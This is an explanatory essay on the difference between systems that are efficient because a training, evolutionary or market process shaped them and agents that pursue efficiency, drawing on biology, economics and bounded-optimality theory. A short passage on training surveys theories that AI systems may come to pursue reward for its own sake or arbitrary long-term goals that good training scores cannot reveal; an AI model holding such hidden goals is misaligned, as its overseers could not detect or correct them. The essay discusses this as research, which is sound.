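# Being efficient and caring about efficiency: how optimised systems differ from agents that pursue efficiency

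## What is the difference between being efficient and caring about efficiency?

Efficiency is how much of a stated output a system gets from stated inputs. A light bulb, a bacterium, a bakery and a chess program can all be efficient, and the light bulb is efficient without trying to be. A driver who plans her route to save petrol uses little of it because she is trying to. Ordinary English uses the same word for both cases. The difference matters in debates about artificial intelligence, where Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) predicts that autonomous systems will work to get the most from every joule, which is a claim about what such systems try to do.

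The word "efficient" has long been ambiguous. Alexander (2009), in *The Concept of Efficiency*, finds a likely origin for it in the "efficient cause" of medieval philosophy, the active principle that produces a change. Scholastic writers applied this idea to God, without measuring anything. Efficiency as a measured ratio came much later, with industrial engines and the science of heat. People still use the older sense when they call an administrator efficient without having counted the inputs. So the word can refer to a measurement of a machine or a virtue of an agent, and it is easy to switch between the two senses during an argument.

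### Output over input

In engineering the definition is a ratio:

efficiency = yield achieved ÷ resources used

An efficiency ratio can't be calculated until someone decides what counts as output and what counts as input. The economist Paul Heyne illustrates this in an Econlib article using thermodynamics. Energy is neither created nor destroyed, so if an engineer counts all the energy that comes out of a machine, including heat and noise, every machine has an efficiency of exactly one. An engineer who ranks one engine above another is counting only the useful work, which requires a judgement about what is useful.

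Health care is a clear example, because people disagree about what a clinic is for. *Definitions of efficiency*, a short note in the BMJ, relates the inputs of a health service either to intermediate outputs, such as the number of patients treated, or to final outcomes, such as years of life gained. Suppose (the figures are invented) that two clinics each spend £1 million a year. The north clinic treats 5,000 patients with minor complaints and adds 100 years of life. The south clinic treats 1,000 seriously ill patients and adds 400. The north clinic spends £200 per patient and the south clinic £1,000, so the north clinic is five times as efficient by that measure. If we instead divide the same spending by years of life gained, the south clinic is four times as efficient, at £2,500 per year against £10,000.

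Heyne also called terms like "technical efficiency" meaningless and recommended money as the common measure. That seems too strong, since kilometres per litre is a good measure once everybody agrees that distance is the output and fuel the input. But his argument does establish that people have to agree on the output and input before they can measure efficiency.

Efficiency also differs from effectiveness. An effective system gets the result but may use more resources than it needs. Alexander describes efficiency as effectiveness with only as many resources as the task requires.

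### Final and instrumental goals

A person can want something for its own sake, which philosophers call a final goal, or for what it leads to, which they call an instrumental goal. For most people, money is an instrumental goal and pleasure is a final one. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics*, a paper on whether intelligence and motivation go together, applies this vocabulary to machines, defining an AI agent's final goals as the ultimate objectives it is aiming for.

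"Final" is a better word here than the more familiar "intrinsic". As *A Distinction in Value* (1999) explains, an object has intrinsic value in the strict sense when its value depends on its internal properties, and final value when it is valuable as an end. Korsgaard (2012), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, argues that people often treat the two as the same. A family heirloom might have final value without intrinsic value, since its owner may cherish it for its own sake, but because of who once owned it. Efficiency is a relation between inputs and outputs, so it is safer to ask whether an agent wants it as an end than whether it has intrinsic value.

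An agent can value the same thing both for its own sake and for the sake of something else. *How Final and Non-Final Valuing Differ* (Tenen, 2022) gives the example of a cyclist who values a bicycle because it wins races and also admires the sleek design that makes it fast.

### Four robots on the short road

Four robots deliver parcels from a depot to a village, carrying one parcel per trip. They can take a 6 km road or a 10 km road. If we measure output as parcels delivered and input as distance driven, as a stand-in for battery charge, the short road uses 40% less input for the same output. All four robots take the short road on every trip.

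The *shaped robot* has a rule to turn left at the gate, which happens to lead to the short road. It has no map, no measure of distance, and no representation of charge, effort or any other resource. Its efficiency comes from a shaper, the process or designer that picks the behaviour of a shaped system such as this robot. An engineer may have measured both roads and written the rule, or a training procedure may have tried many rules and kept this one. In both cases the result is shaped efficiency, a real saving that the robot does not represent.

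The *cost-signal robot* has an internal quantity that rises as its motors strain, like fatigue in a runner. It drove both roads in trials before entering service and learned to associate each with the level of strain it produced. At the gate, the robot turns away from the road with the higher level. It makes no forecast, and it isn't saving the charge for any purpose.

The *instrumental robot* has a map, a model of its own battery, and the goal of delivering parcels. It works out that the short road leaves more charge, which it expects to be useful if more parcels arrive. The robot pursues efficiency instrumentally, which fits Tenen's account of valuing a thing for the sake of something else. In that account, an agent takes on certain reasons because it wants the thing to contribute to some further end. The robot has a reason to save charge because it wants to deliver parcels.

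The *final-valuing robot* wants to travel few kilometres per parcel for its own sake. It has the same map and battery model, but it chooses without considering what the saved charge might be used for. Even so, it can't value only efficiency. Efficiency is a ratio that includes an output, so the robot needs some idea of what counts as a delivery before it can try to be efficient.

Some people come close to valuing efficiency for its own sake. Alexander calls efficiency a central value in engineering. She allows that engineers working to fixed limits on cost or size may value it only because the specification requires it. But she also argues that efficiency is more than an instrumental value, because the end it serves is mastery of the process itself. Whether that makes it a final goal for any particular engineer is debatable, but the attitude is familiar to anyone who has reorganised a kitchen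 drawer for no practical gain.

Only the instrumental robot and the final-valuing robot pursue efficiency in the full sense. Both act on the fact that one road uses less.

The cost-signal robot is a borderline case. Its signal represents cost, so the robot can be wrong about cost. A faulty sensor could report heavy strain on an easy road, and the robot would then avoid a cost that wasn't there. The shaped robot can't make that mistake, because a fixed left turn carries no information about distance, true or false. But the cost signal only influences what the robot does, which seems to fall short of several philosophers' accounts of valuing that Tenen reviews. Thomas Scanlon's account requires the valuer to see herself as having reasons for certain attitudes and actions. Samuel Scheffler's account of noninstrumental valuing requires a disposition to treat certain considerations as reasons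 when deliberating. David Lewis's account requires a desire to desire the thing. The cost-signal robot doesn't deliberate, and it has no attitude towards its own strain.

These are accounts of human valuing, and they won't persuade someone who thinks that any inner state that tracks resource use and steers behaviour towards using less is a simple kind of caring. The disagreement is partly about where to draw a line through differences of degree. Treating the case as borderline does no harm, as long as nobody treats evidence that a system tracks its resource use as evidence that it has a goal.

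After a thousand deliveries, each robot has logged a thousand left turns and 6,000 km of outward driving, compared with the 10,000 km it would have driven on the long road. The logs are good evidence that all four robots are efficient, measured in parcels delivered per kilometre, but we can't use them to tell the robots apart because the four logs are identical.

### Selection and prediction

If the record of what a system did can't show whether it cares about efficiency, the way its behaviour came about might. *Optimisation: Selective versus Predictive*, a LessWrong post by Raymond Douglas (2026), distinguishes two processes that can make an entity very good at achieving some outcome. Predictions about how to reach the outcome may guide the behaviour, or some process may have selected the behaviour because it reaches the outcome.

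Douglas pairs examples of selection with examples of prediction. Bacteria develop resistance to antibiotics by selection, whereas a hacker finds a way into a secure system by prediction. Similarly, flowers evolved alongside their pollinators, whereas people modify crops deliberately. Many cases are mixed, such as dog breeding, in which humans select with a purpose. Douglas says that the binary is imperfect and that every predictive optimiser ultimately came from a selective process.

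He warns of three mistakes that come from treating a selected system as a purely predictive one. An observer may expect it to cope with new conditions better than it will. She may credit it with an intention it lacks. And she may underrate how well optimised it is, because she sees little computation going on and forgets how much searching the selective process has already done. A visitor watching the shaped robot could make the last two mistakes. When it turns left, she might suppose that it is trying to save its battery. If she then opened it and found only a one-line rule, she might decide that the choice of road was luck.

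The distinction between selection and prediction doesn't line up neatly with the four conditions, though. A footnote in *Optimisation* counts behaviour as guided by prediction if the entity makes the predictions itself or if a predicting entity crafted it. On that definition, a shaped robot's behaviour is guided by prediction if its engineer measured the roads, even though the robot predicts nothing. One commenter also suggests that where conditions vary a great deal from place to place, selection may most easily produce an agent that makes its own predictions and adjusts to local conditions itself, which would be an instrumental robot. Selection and prediction describe how behaviour came to fit the outcome, while the four conditions describe what is inside the system now, so a history of selection is at most a hint about whether they hold.

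In the same literature, Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019) uses "selection" in another sense, to distinguish one kind of optimisation from control. *Control vs Selection*, a later post on Demski's idea, illustrates control with a heat-seeking missile, which steers step by step towards more heat, and selection with a device that could teleport its user anywhere and back until the user found the target. In this sense, selection can happen inside a mind that compares options before acting, though Douglas would call much of that prediction. What follows uses "selection" in Douglas's sense.

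### Gradient descent and reward

Douglas lists "gradient descent on Atari games" among his examples of selection. Gradient descent is the standard method for training neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training needs a loss, a single number that measures how badly the network is doing. Google's *Linear regression*, part of an introductory course, gives the procedure: calculate the loss, find the direction in which to change the weights so that the loss falls, change them, and repeat until further rounds make little difference. In symbols, each round is

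new weights = old weights − η × ∇L

where ∇L is the slope of the loss with respect to the weights and η is a small number that sets the size of the step.

When a system learns by acting, as in a video game, the training process scores the results, and the score is the reward. Douglas cites with approval the view that training shapes the system into something that takes high-reward actions, and that it need not want reward at all. This view contrasts with everyday speech, in which people often talk as if the system wants its reward the way a dog wants a biscuit.

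A commenter under *Optimisation* objected to calling gradient descent a form of selection. Natural selection starts with a varied population, culls part of it, and repeats. Gradient descent works on a single network, with no competing candidates. The commenter added that this difference may have consequences, and cited work in which training a language model with an evolutionary method led to different behaviour from training it with gradient descent.

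Another commenter replied that the two are the same "with a squint". Both move through a huge space of possible designs in small local steps, with little or no foresight. One can picture gradient descent as choosing the small step expected to reduce the loss most.

*Genes did misalignment first* credits Oly Sourbut with a set of conditions under which natural selection and gradient descent are equivalent. In the argument, a parent has two offspring, each differing from it by a tiny random mutation that is equally likely to point in any direction. The fitter offspring is more likely to become the next parent. For very small mutations, the difference in fitness between the two depends only on how far each mutation points up the slope of fitness. Averaged over many trials, the sideways parts of the mutations cancel, leaving a step up the slope. Each generation is therefore a noisy gradient step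 that increases fitness instead of decreasing loss. No real population meets all the conditions, which are that fitness doesn't change over time, genomes vary continuously and, in the simplest version, there is no sexual recombination.

Steven Frank's *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) goes further and puts both processes under a single equation:

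Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

Here Δθ is the change in the parameters, f is the slope of performance, M rescales the step according to curvature, b adds effects such as momentum, and ξ is noise. Natural selection and stochastic gradient descent (which estimates the slope from samples of the data) are both special cases of this equation, but so are Newton's method and Bayesian updating, which few people would call selection. The equation covers nearly every learning algorithm, so it can't show that gradient descent particularly resembles evolution.

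The objector is right about the strict meaning of "selection", and the equivalence holds only in an idealised limit, so it would be rash to use it to apply detailed conclusions about evolution to neural networks. But the distinction between being efficient and pursuing efficiency requires only that gradient descent can make a system's behaviour fit an outcome without the system representing that outcome. Gradient descent can do this without a population. The term "shaper" covers both processes, whether or not gradient descent counts as selection.

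A shaper of this kind has only behaviour to go on, so it faces the same difficulty as someone reading the logs. Suppose that a training process gives a robot 10 points per parcel and deducts 1 point per kilometre, so that a trip scores 4 points by the short road and none by the long one. All four robots score 4 points on every trip, including the one that has no concept of a kilometre. Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model* describes the same situation among rival theories of what advanced AI systems will want. Some researchers predict that such systems will pursue reward for its own sake. Others think that reward only "chisels" a mixture of context-dependent habits into them, and others expect some almost arbitrary long-term goal. The justification for each theory is that an AI with that motivation would behave in ways that score well in training. A high score is therefore no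 reason to prefer one theory to another, just as the depot can't work out from 4 points a trip which of its robots is trying to save anything.

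## How do evolution and markets produce efficiency that nobody aims at?

Natural selection was shaping organisms, and market competition was shaping firms, long before gradient descent existed. Both processes can leave behind survivors that waste very little, even if none of them was trying to save anything.

### A saving that spreads by itself

Imagine bacteria in a pond (the case is invented). They make an enzyme for digesting a sugar that the pond doesn't contain, and making it costs energy. In one cell, a copying error breaks the gene for the enzyme. The cell's descendants inherit the broken gene, put the spare energy into growth, and leave 5% more offspring per generation than their neighbours. If s is that advantage and p is the mutants' share of the population, then, leaving chance aside,

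new p = p(1 + s) ÷ (1 + ps)

With a selection coefficient of s = 0.05, mutants that start at 1% of the population pass 99% after about 190 generations. Nearly all the bacteria in the pond then need less food per offspring than their ancestors did. The saving comes from a broken gene, and nothing inside the bacteria measures it.

Natural selection needs variation, inheritance, and differences in how many offspring the variants leave. Tooby and Cosmides (1992), in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*, describe how this process, repeated over many generations, builds complicated organisms. Most random changes damage the organism and disappear. A few help it reproduce, and these spread until they replace the alternatives. Later changes build on them. The result looks engineered, although the process has no foresight.

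Selection favours efficiency only so far as saving resources leads to more offspring. As Tooby and Cosmides point out, selection doesn't act on changes with negligible effects on reproduction, which spread or vanish by chance. A saving that reduces the number of offspring will tend to vanish, as when a hare conserves energy while a fox is chasing it and is caught before it can breed.

The saving also depends on the conditions that actually occurred. If the missing sugar washes into the pond one day and the usual food runs out, the mutants will starve next to food that their ancestors could have eaten. (The AI researcher Steve Omohundro contrasts evolution on this point with self-improving systems, which he expects to prepare for conditions they haven't met.)

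### Executing adaptations

Tooby and Cosmides conclude that organisms are "adaptation-executers" rather than fitness-maximisers, where fitness is roughly success in passing on inherited traits. Selection in past generations built mechanisms that, together with present surroundings, cause behaviour now. In their example, a woman called Susan salts her eggs. To explain this, we should ask what mechanism makes people like salt, and how that mechanism matched the body's needs and the supply of salt in the Pleistocene, the epoch in which much of human evolution took place. It would be a mistake to ask how Susan is increasing her fitness by salting her eggs.

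They accept that some evolved mechanisms do seek goals, but expect these to be proximate goals such as staying warm or protecting an infant. They also say that a goal like having as many offspring as possible is probably impossible to build into any computational system. That seems too strong, since a person who understands reproduction could presumably adopt this goal. The much weaker claim that selection didn't give people this goal is more plausible.

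Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, brought the argument to a wider audience in *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007), which uses the example of taste buds. Fifty thousand years ago, sugar and fat were scarce, and a taste for them led people to food they needed. Taste buds haven't changed, but many people now live among cheap ice cream. He compares this with a Phillips screwdriver, which doesn't reshape itself to fit a flat-head screw because it has only a shape, and the purpose of turning screws was in its designer's mind.

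A chess program seeks good positions by executing instructions, so the two levels of explanation are compatible. One could object that an organism may likewise maximise its expected fitness by executing adaptations, and make mistakes when its surroundings are unfamiliar. But a typical chess program calculates a score for the positions it might reach and picks moves by comparing the scores, whereas a taste bud calculates nothing about descendants.

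This difference affects what we should predict. People who eat too many calories and too few micronutrients do not begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers distasteful. *adaptation executors*, a LessWrong reference page, notes that they might if taste buds were trying to maximise fitness.

### Reasons without a reasoner

It still seems natural to say that there is a reason for the bacteria not to make the enzyme. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls such reasons "free-floating rationales". They explain why a trait spread, but neither the organism nor anyone else has them in mind. For example, a newly hatched cuckoo pushes the other eggs out of the nest. The rationale is that the chick will get more food from its foster parents, but it doesn't know this.

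In *The Evolution of Reasons*, Dennett (2014) distinguishes "how come" explanations, which give the causes of something, from "what for" explanations, which give its purpose. He thinks evolution began with only the first kind and arrived at the second. As Rouse puts it in *The Evolution of Articulated Reasons*, organisms on this account have reasons for what they do, although they can't represent those reasons to themselves or give them to others.

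A sceptic may be right that a rationale no mind holds is nothing more than the facts about which bacteria reproduced and why the broken gene helped them. It is still a useful summary, because we can use it to predict what will happen over many generations. If the sugar returned for good, the reason for not making the enzyme would disappear, and we'd expect any cells with a working gene to spread again. We can't use the rationale to predict that a particular bacterium will notice the sugar and change its behaviour within hours.

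### The parallel with altruism

Biologists and philosophers have worked through a very similar ambiguity in the word "altruism". In *Unto Others* (1998), Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson distinguish evolutionary from psychological altruism. Behaviour is evolutionarily altruistic if it raises others' fitness and lowers the actor's own. A person is psychologically altruistic if she wants others to do well as an end in itself.

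Evolutionary and psychological altruism can each occur without the other. An insect with no thoughts about anybody's welfare can be an evolutionary altruist. A mother who cares about her children for their own sake is a psychological altruist, even though looking after them spreads her genes. Efficiency can likewise describe either effects or motives.

Sober and Wilson also ask which motives evolution would be likely to produce. Suppose that children survive only if their parents help them. One parent wants her child to do well for the child's own sake. Another wants only her own pleasure, and helps because her child's distress makes her miserable. They argue that the first parent is more reliable, because the second helps only as long as her child's distress makes her miserable and she believes that helping will relieve her misery. The philosopher Stephen Stich objected that evolution could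 have made such beliefs very hard to dislodge, in which case the selfish parent would be just as reliable. If so, we can't use reliability to infer which kind of parent evolved.

A similar argument for efficiency would say that selection should produce animals that want to save energy for its own sake. Its premise is weaker, because a child's survival nearly always helps a parent's fitness, while saving energy helps only in some circumstances. The hare needs to rest in the morning but use energy freely when the fox arrives. A fixed desire to use little energy would be a poor guide, and a signal that other needs can override looks more useful.

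Samir Okasha (2018), in *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, argues that biologists can describe an organism as having a goal if it has what he calls unity of purpose. This means that its evolved traits contribute to a single overall goal, normally its survival and reproduction, and don't work against each other. Some genes break this unity, such as a segregation distorter, which ends up in more than half of an animal's sperm or eggs, often harming the animal. Okasha is more wary of treating natural selection itself as an agent that chooses among designs.

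Okasha's condition can hold for organisms without minds, so meeting it is not evidence that an organism wants anything. A biologist can reasonably say that a plant closes its pores to save water. This describes how the trait fits with the rest of the plant. Saying that the plant represents water as something to save is a further claim that needs different evidence.

### Lucky firms and sunlit leaves

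The economist Armen Alchian made the same separation for business in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950). He argued that under uncertainty a firm often can't know which action would maximise its profit, though economists usually assumed that firms do maximise it. Firms that make profits still survive, whether they planned well, copied a neighbour or were lucky, while those that make losses eventually close. Survival requires only a positive profit, so the survivors needn't be the best possible firms.

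Alchian imagines thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. After a while, only the travellers on that road are still driving, and an observer might call them wise, efficient and foresighted. If someone then moved the petrol to another road, the pattern of traffic would change even though no traveller had changed course. An economist who knows where the petrol is can predict the traffic without knowing the drivers' motives.

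Milton Friedman's *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953) argues that economists may assume firms act as if they were maximising their returns. Friedman compares this to supposing that each leaf on a tree deliberately seeks as much sunlight as possible, given the position of its neighbours. Leaves don't deliberately seek anything, but the assumption predicts where they will be. Whatever causes a firm's behaviour, the firm will tend to prosper if that behaviour is close to what maximisation requires and lose resources if it isn't.

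An "as if" assumption is reliable as long as the process that made it true keeps working. Sidney Winter, another economist, pointed out in 1964 that selection among firms needs something like inheritance. A firm that makes the right decision once by accident and then adopts worse habits will still use the profits from that decision to grow. Friedman's argument therefore works best where firms have stable routines and conditions change slowly. Even there, it supports predictions about what firms do, but it doesn't show that managers want to maximise returns, which is a claim about motives that Friedman was careful not to make.

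### Random traders in an efficient market

In Alchian's story, the efficient travellers are the ones who survive, but Gode and Sunder (1993) tested a market in which no trader needed any skill. In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, they replaced human traders with programs that made random bids and offers, then measured allocative efficiency, which is the total gain from the trades made divided by the largest total gain possible.

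Tubaro (2009), in *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?*, gives a small example of how this works. Buyers would pay at most 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 for five units of a good, and sellers would accept at least 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1. The gain from a trade is the buyer's value minus the seller's cost. The total gain is highest, at 24 − 9 = 15, when the three highest-value buyers buy from the three lowest-cost sellers. If all five units change hands, it falls to 30 − 25 = 5, or 33% efficiency.

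Gode and Sunder's market was a double auction, in which buyers can post bids and sellers can post offers at any time, and a trade happens when a bid meets or exceeds an offer. They ran it with two kinds of program, both of which chose prices at random. The unconstrained traders could choose any price in a fixed range, so a buyer could pay far more than the good was worth to her. The constrained traders could not bid above their value as buyers or ask for less than their cost as sellers. Human traders took part in markets with the same values and costs.

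In the five markets, the constrained programs captured between about 97% and almost 100% of the possible gains. The unconstrained programs captured about 90% in the best cases and less than 50% in the worst. Human traders captured between about 90% and 100%, so the constrained programs, which traded at random, did roughly as well as people.

The ban on losses can't explain this alone. In Tubaro's example, the buyer at 10 could trade with the seller at 9, the buyer at 8 with the seller at 7, and so on. Nobody would lose, but efficiency would be only 33%. The auction makes this outcome unlikely because only the highest bid and the lowest offer stand at any moment. A buyer who draws a random bid between 0 and 10 will usually outbid one who draws between 0 and 2. High-value buyers and low-cost sellers therefore tend to trade first, and most of those who shouldn't trade never find a partner.

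Gode and Sunder called the ban on losses "market discipline", meaning that the market imposes it on traders. Tubaro argues that the ban makes the traders partly rational, because they accept only trades that leave them better off, even though they don't look for the best trade. Gjerstad and Shachat (2021), in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, also dispute Gode and Sunder's interpretation. If the ban is a budget limit, a buyer can never hold more money than the good is worth to her, which would be an odd rule for a market to enforce. These critics seem right that "zero intelligence" is a misnomer. But a trader who refuses to lose money isn't trying to make the whole market efficient, and no program in the experiment represented the total gain.

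The result also depends on details of the auction. *Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* replicated the experiment and traced the high efficiency to an overlooked rule that cancelled all outstanding bids and offers after each trade, so everyone drew new prices. In *Don't Let Your Robots Grow Up To Be Traders*, markets of simple robots stop being efficient once time matters, whereas human markets still converge. Sunder (2023), in *The importance of structural rationality*, accepts the more limited conclusion that only some market outcomes are sensitive to how intelligent the traders are.

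Prices are among the sensitive outcomes. Cliff and Bruten, in *Zero is Not Enough*, showed that the average price among random traders can be far from the theoretical equilibrium when supply and demand are asymmetric. Cliff (2008), in *Market-Based Systems*, explains that trades can occur only where the range of random bids overlaps the range of random offers. If that overlap is symmetric about the equilibrium price, the average price is close to equilibrium. Otherwise, it is off by a predictable amount. On this view, the traders in the original experiment traded near the equilibrium price because of the shape of the supply and demand curves the experimenters had chosen. Cliff's alternative, a program that adjusts its profit margin after seeing other traders' prices, succeeded where the random traders had failed.

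This criticism weakens the claim about prices more than the claim about efficiency, because a price only divides the gain between buyer and seller. When the buyer willing to pay 10 trades with the seller willing to accept 1, the total gain is 9 at any price. At a price of 5.5, each gains 4.5. At 9.5, the buyer gains only 0.5 and the seller gains 8.5, but the market is just as efficient.

A trader's own efficiency therefore needs a separate measure. Cliff reports experiments at IBM in 2001 in which people traded against programs. His adaptive program had an average efficiency of 1.030, and the humans 0.876. A market can't capture more than all the possible gain, so a score above 1 must compare what a trader earned with what it would have earned at the equilibrium price. The programs took some of the gain that would otherwise have gone to the people.

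Efficient parts can also make a wasteful whole. Trees in a forest put a great deal of wood into trunks to reach the light above their neighbours. Richard Dawkins has pointed out that if they all stayed short, they would get the same sunlight with much less wood. Each tree may be well adapted to the competition, while the forest gains little from the extra wood. So efficiency at one level is weak evidence about other levels, whether we reason from a market to its traders or from a tree to its forest.

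### When evolution adds a cost signal

The bacteria, the leaves and the random traders are all cases of shaped efficiency, but animals are often more complicated. *Willpower, Human and Machine*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes evolution as first fixing particular behaviours, such as growing towards light, and later producing drives such as hunger. Hunger makes a person want food, and she works out where it is, even though no gene specifies opening a fridge and eating a slice of cheese. A feeling of effort could similarly turn an animal away from demanding actions, even ones its ancestors never met.

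Wouter Kool and colleagues (2010), in *Decision Making and the Avoidance of Cognitive Demand*, looked for such a signal in mental work. In one experiment, people repeatedly chose between two decks of cards showing coloured numbers. Depending on the colour, they had to judge either whether the number was odd or even, or whether it was above or below five. The task changed on about 90% of cards in one deck and about 10% in the other. Changing tasks is demanding, and people tended to prefer the deck with fewer changes.

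Across six experiments, avoiding errors and saving time didn't fully account for this preference. It also appeared in people who hadn't noticed that the decks differed, so something other than a conscious plan to save effort must have steered them away from the harder deck. The preference responded to incentives, as we would expect if the brain weighs demand against reward rather than simply avoiding hard work.

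Walking allows a cleaner test because experimenters can change how much energy it takes. People normally walk with a step frequency close to the one that uses least energy. Evolution might have fixed this frequency, or walkers might be adjusting it to the effort they experience, and we can't tell which by watching ordinary walking. Jessica Selinger and colleagues (2015), in *Humans Can Continuously Optimize Energetic Cost during Walking*, fitted people with robotic exoskeletons at the knees. The devices resisted the legs more at some step frequencies than at others, which moved the frequency that used least energy above or below the walker's usual one.

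The walkers moved to the new optimum within minutes, for energy savings of less than 5%. When the experimenters pushed them away from it, they returned within seconds, which suggests that they had learned which rhythm used the least energy. Some began to adapt only after they had been led through other frequencies. A fixed habit, like the shaped robot's left turn, would have stayed the same. The walkers must therefore have been responding to some internal quantity that rose and fell with energy use. It need not have been energy itself, and could have been strain in the legs.

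None of this requires the walkers to value efficiency, and people sometimes value effort instead. *The Effort Paradox* (Inzlicht and colleagues, 2018) reviews evidence that people both dislike effort and value it. In an experiment by Michael Norton and colleagues (2012), people who had assembled a plain IKEA storage box bid an average of $0.78 for it, while others bid an average of $0.48 for an identical box that was already assembled. The builders may have valued the product rather than the work, but people also seek out effort even when it produces nothing they can keep, as mountaineers do. One explanation in the review is that when hard work repeatedly brings rewards, the feeling of effort can become rewarding too.

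A mountaineer gets tired like anyone else and probably places her feet economically, but she may still refuse the cable car. Refusing it is inefficient if the output is a person at the summit, but if the output is a climb, the cable car doesn't produce one. Her fatigue reflects how much effort the climb takes and doesn't determine her goal in climbing.

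## When does an efficient design include an agent that weighs its own costs?

The bacteria in the pond saved energy without measuring it, while the walkers in exoskeletons adjusted their steps to some internal sign of effort. A designer who wants an efficient machine can likewise work out the most efficient way to do the job herself and build it in, or she can give the machine a way to compare the time and energy its options would take as it works. But making that comparison also takes time and energy, so a machine that does it may be less efficient than one that doesn't.

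### Choosing a program instead of an action

Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, made this problem precise for computers. They started from the standard account of rational choice, in which a perfectly rational agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is, and expected utility is its average, weighted by probability. No real machine can meet this standard in a complicated environment, because calculating the best action takes time and the situation changes in the meantime. A chess computer programmed to search every line of play to the end would find the best move, but it might take 10^50 times too long, and it would run out of time and lose the game.

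Their solution was to compare whole programs instead of single actions. Take a particular machine M, with its speed and memory. Let L be the set of all programs that M can run, and let E be the environments it might face, each with a probability. V(l, M, E) is the average utility of whatever happens when M runs program l in those environments. The bounded-optimal program is then

l* = argmax V(l, M, E), over all l in L

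where "argmax" picks out the program with the highest V. For a computer with 8 megabytes of memory, L contains up to 2^67,108,864 programs, most of which can't play legal chess. But the number is finite, so at least one of them has the best expected result against grandmasters under tournament rules. There is no separate penalty for slow thinking in the formula. A program that thinks for too long loses on time, and its V is lower as a result.

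The utility function in this definition belongs to the designer. Russell and Subramanian treat it as external to the agent, and say that a design may represent it explicitly but doesn't have to. A design doesn't have to represent costs either. A bounded-optimal program makes the best possible use of its machine, but it might contain no code about time, energy or memory.

"Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents" gives the example of an automatic mail sorter. A camera scans the address on a letter, and the machine has to send the letter to a bin, or reject it, before the next letter arrives and causes a jam. The program can use several recognition procedures, each with a known quality and running time. If the deadline is always the same, the best program just runs the most accurate procedure that finishes in time.

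In a numerical example with an uncertain deadline, three procedures have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and take 2, 5 and 7 seconds, and the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment within ten seconds. Running them in order, shortest first, scores 0.25 on average. Running only the most accurate one scores 0.21, because 70% of the time the deadline arrives before it has finished. Someone other than the sorter has to do this calculation. Like the shaped robot that always turned left at the gate, the sorter follows a fixed routine, though a more elaborate one. It runs its procedures in order and, when the next letter arrives, acts on the best answer it has so far, without ever estimating how much time is left.

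### The cost of thinking about the cost of thinking

An efficient machine might seem to need metareasoning, which is reasoning about whether further reasoning is worth the time it takes. In 1971 the statistician I. J. Good proposed a standard he called "type II" rationality, which means maximising expected utility while taking the costs of deliberation into account. Russell and Subramanian interpret this as requiring the agent to find the best combination of calculation and action for every decision. Under this standard, a chess program with a time limit on each move would examine whichever series of positions led it to the best move before time ran out.

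But finding the right series of positions is itself a calculation that takes time. So the agent ought to consider whether that calculation is worth doing, which takes more time, and so on. If it must justify every piece of reasoning with an earlier one, it can never begin. Doing just one round of metareasoning perfectly doesn't help, because deciding what to think about is often harder than the original problem. For chess, Good himself suggested a fairly simple procedure that Russell and Subramanian describe as nearly practical but far from optimal.

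The regress stops once we judge the program as a whole. Some part of any program has to run without another part first checking that it is worthwhile. This does no harm if the whole program scores better than the alternatives. One chess program might stop looking ahead after a minute by a fixed rule, while another might estimate the value of looking further with a quick formula that it never re-examines. The designer can compare their results and keep the better one. Metareasoning is then an optional feature, like a larger library of openings, and it belongs in the design only if the program performs better with it despite the time it uses.

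Simple kinds of metareasoning are often worth the computation they use. Many game-playing programs search one move ahead, then two, then three, so that they always have a reasonable move ready when time runs out. This technique, called iterative deepening, gives the program some control over how long it searches and takes very little extra computation.

Judging whole programs can leave the designer with a similar regress, because the designer has to decide how long to spend comparing them. Russell and Subramanian acknowledge that they can't yet name the best chess program for an 8-megabyte PC. But a program can be bounded-optimal whether or not anyone knows it, just as a city has a shortest route even if nobody has mapped it. The designer also has to search only once, while the program may run millions of times. If natural selection shapes the program, nobody deliberates, so the regress never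 starts, though selection may take a very long time and never reach the best design.

### From a constant action to self-redesign

Russell and Subramanian proved their results for machines simple enough to analyse. Omohundro's *Design Principles for Safe AGI* (2011) takes a broader and less rigorous approach to the same problem. Its premise is that full rationality requires more resources than real systems have, but that these systems aren't irrational in arbitrary ways, because something has shaped them for a purpose. Evolution shapes organisms to survive and replicate, economies shape corporations to make profits, and parents shape children to fit into society.

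In 2012 Omohundro gave a formula for what he called "rationally-shaped systems". The shaped system is a simple machine with an internal state x. When it receives a sensation S at time t, it moves to a new state according to a rule T, so that x(t+1) = T(S(t), x(t)). A second rule, A, gives the action it takes in each state. The shaper picks A and T from a class C of machines with limited computing power, in order to maximise

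Σ U(S1, …, SN) × P(S1, …, SN | A(x1), …, A(xN))

The sum runs over every possible sequence of sensations. U is how desirable a sequence is to the shaper, and P is how likely the shaper thinks that sequence is, given the actions the system would take. Like bounded optimality, the formula ranks complete designs.

Omohundro (2013), in *Autonomous systems will be approximately rational*, asks readers to imagine designing Iron Dome, the Israeli missile defence system. Mistakes could kill many people, so the designers have a strong motive to optimise it. They have to include the possible deaths in their calculations, but the software might work using only flight paths and firing times.

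The formula assumes that the shaper is fully rational. That may be roughly true of a careful engineer, but evolution and markets don't calculate anything, and the firms that survive in Alchian's account aren't necessarily the best possible. For evolution and markets, the formula describes an ideal that the process may or may not approach.

Omohundro then considers how the best design changes as more computation becomes available. When computation is very scarce, the system should not reason at all and should always do the same thing. For a machine on a line with a reward at the far left and a punishment at the far right, always moving left is optimal. With slightly more computation, the system should respond to sensations. A machine on a two-dimensional grid, with a reward in the middle and punishments round the edge, can sense which side of the middle it is on and move towards it, without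 remembering where it has been.

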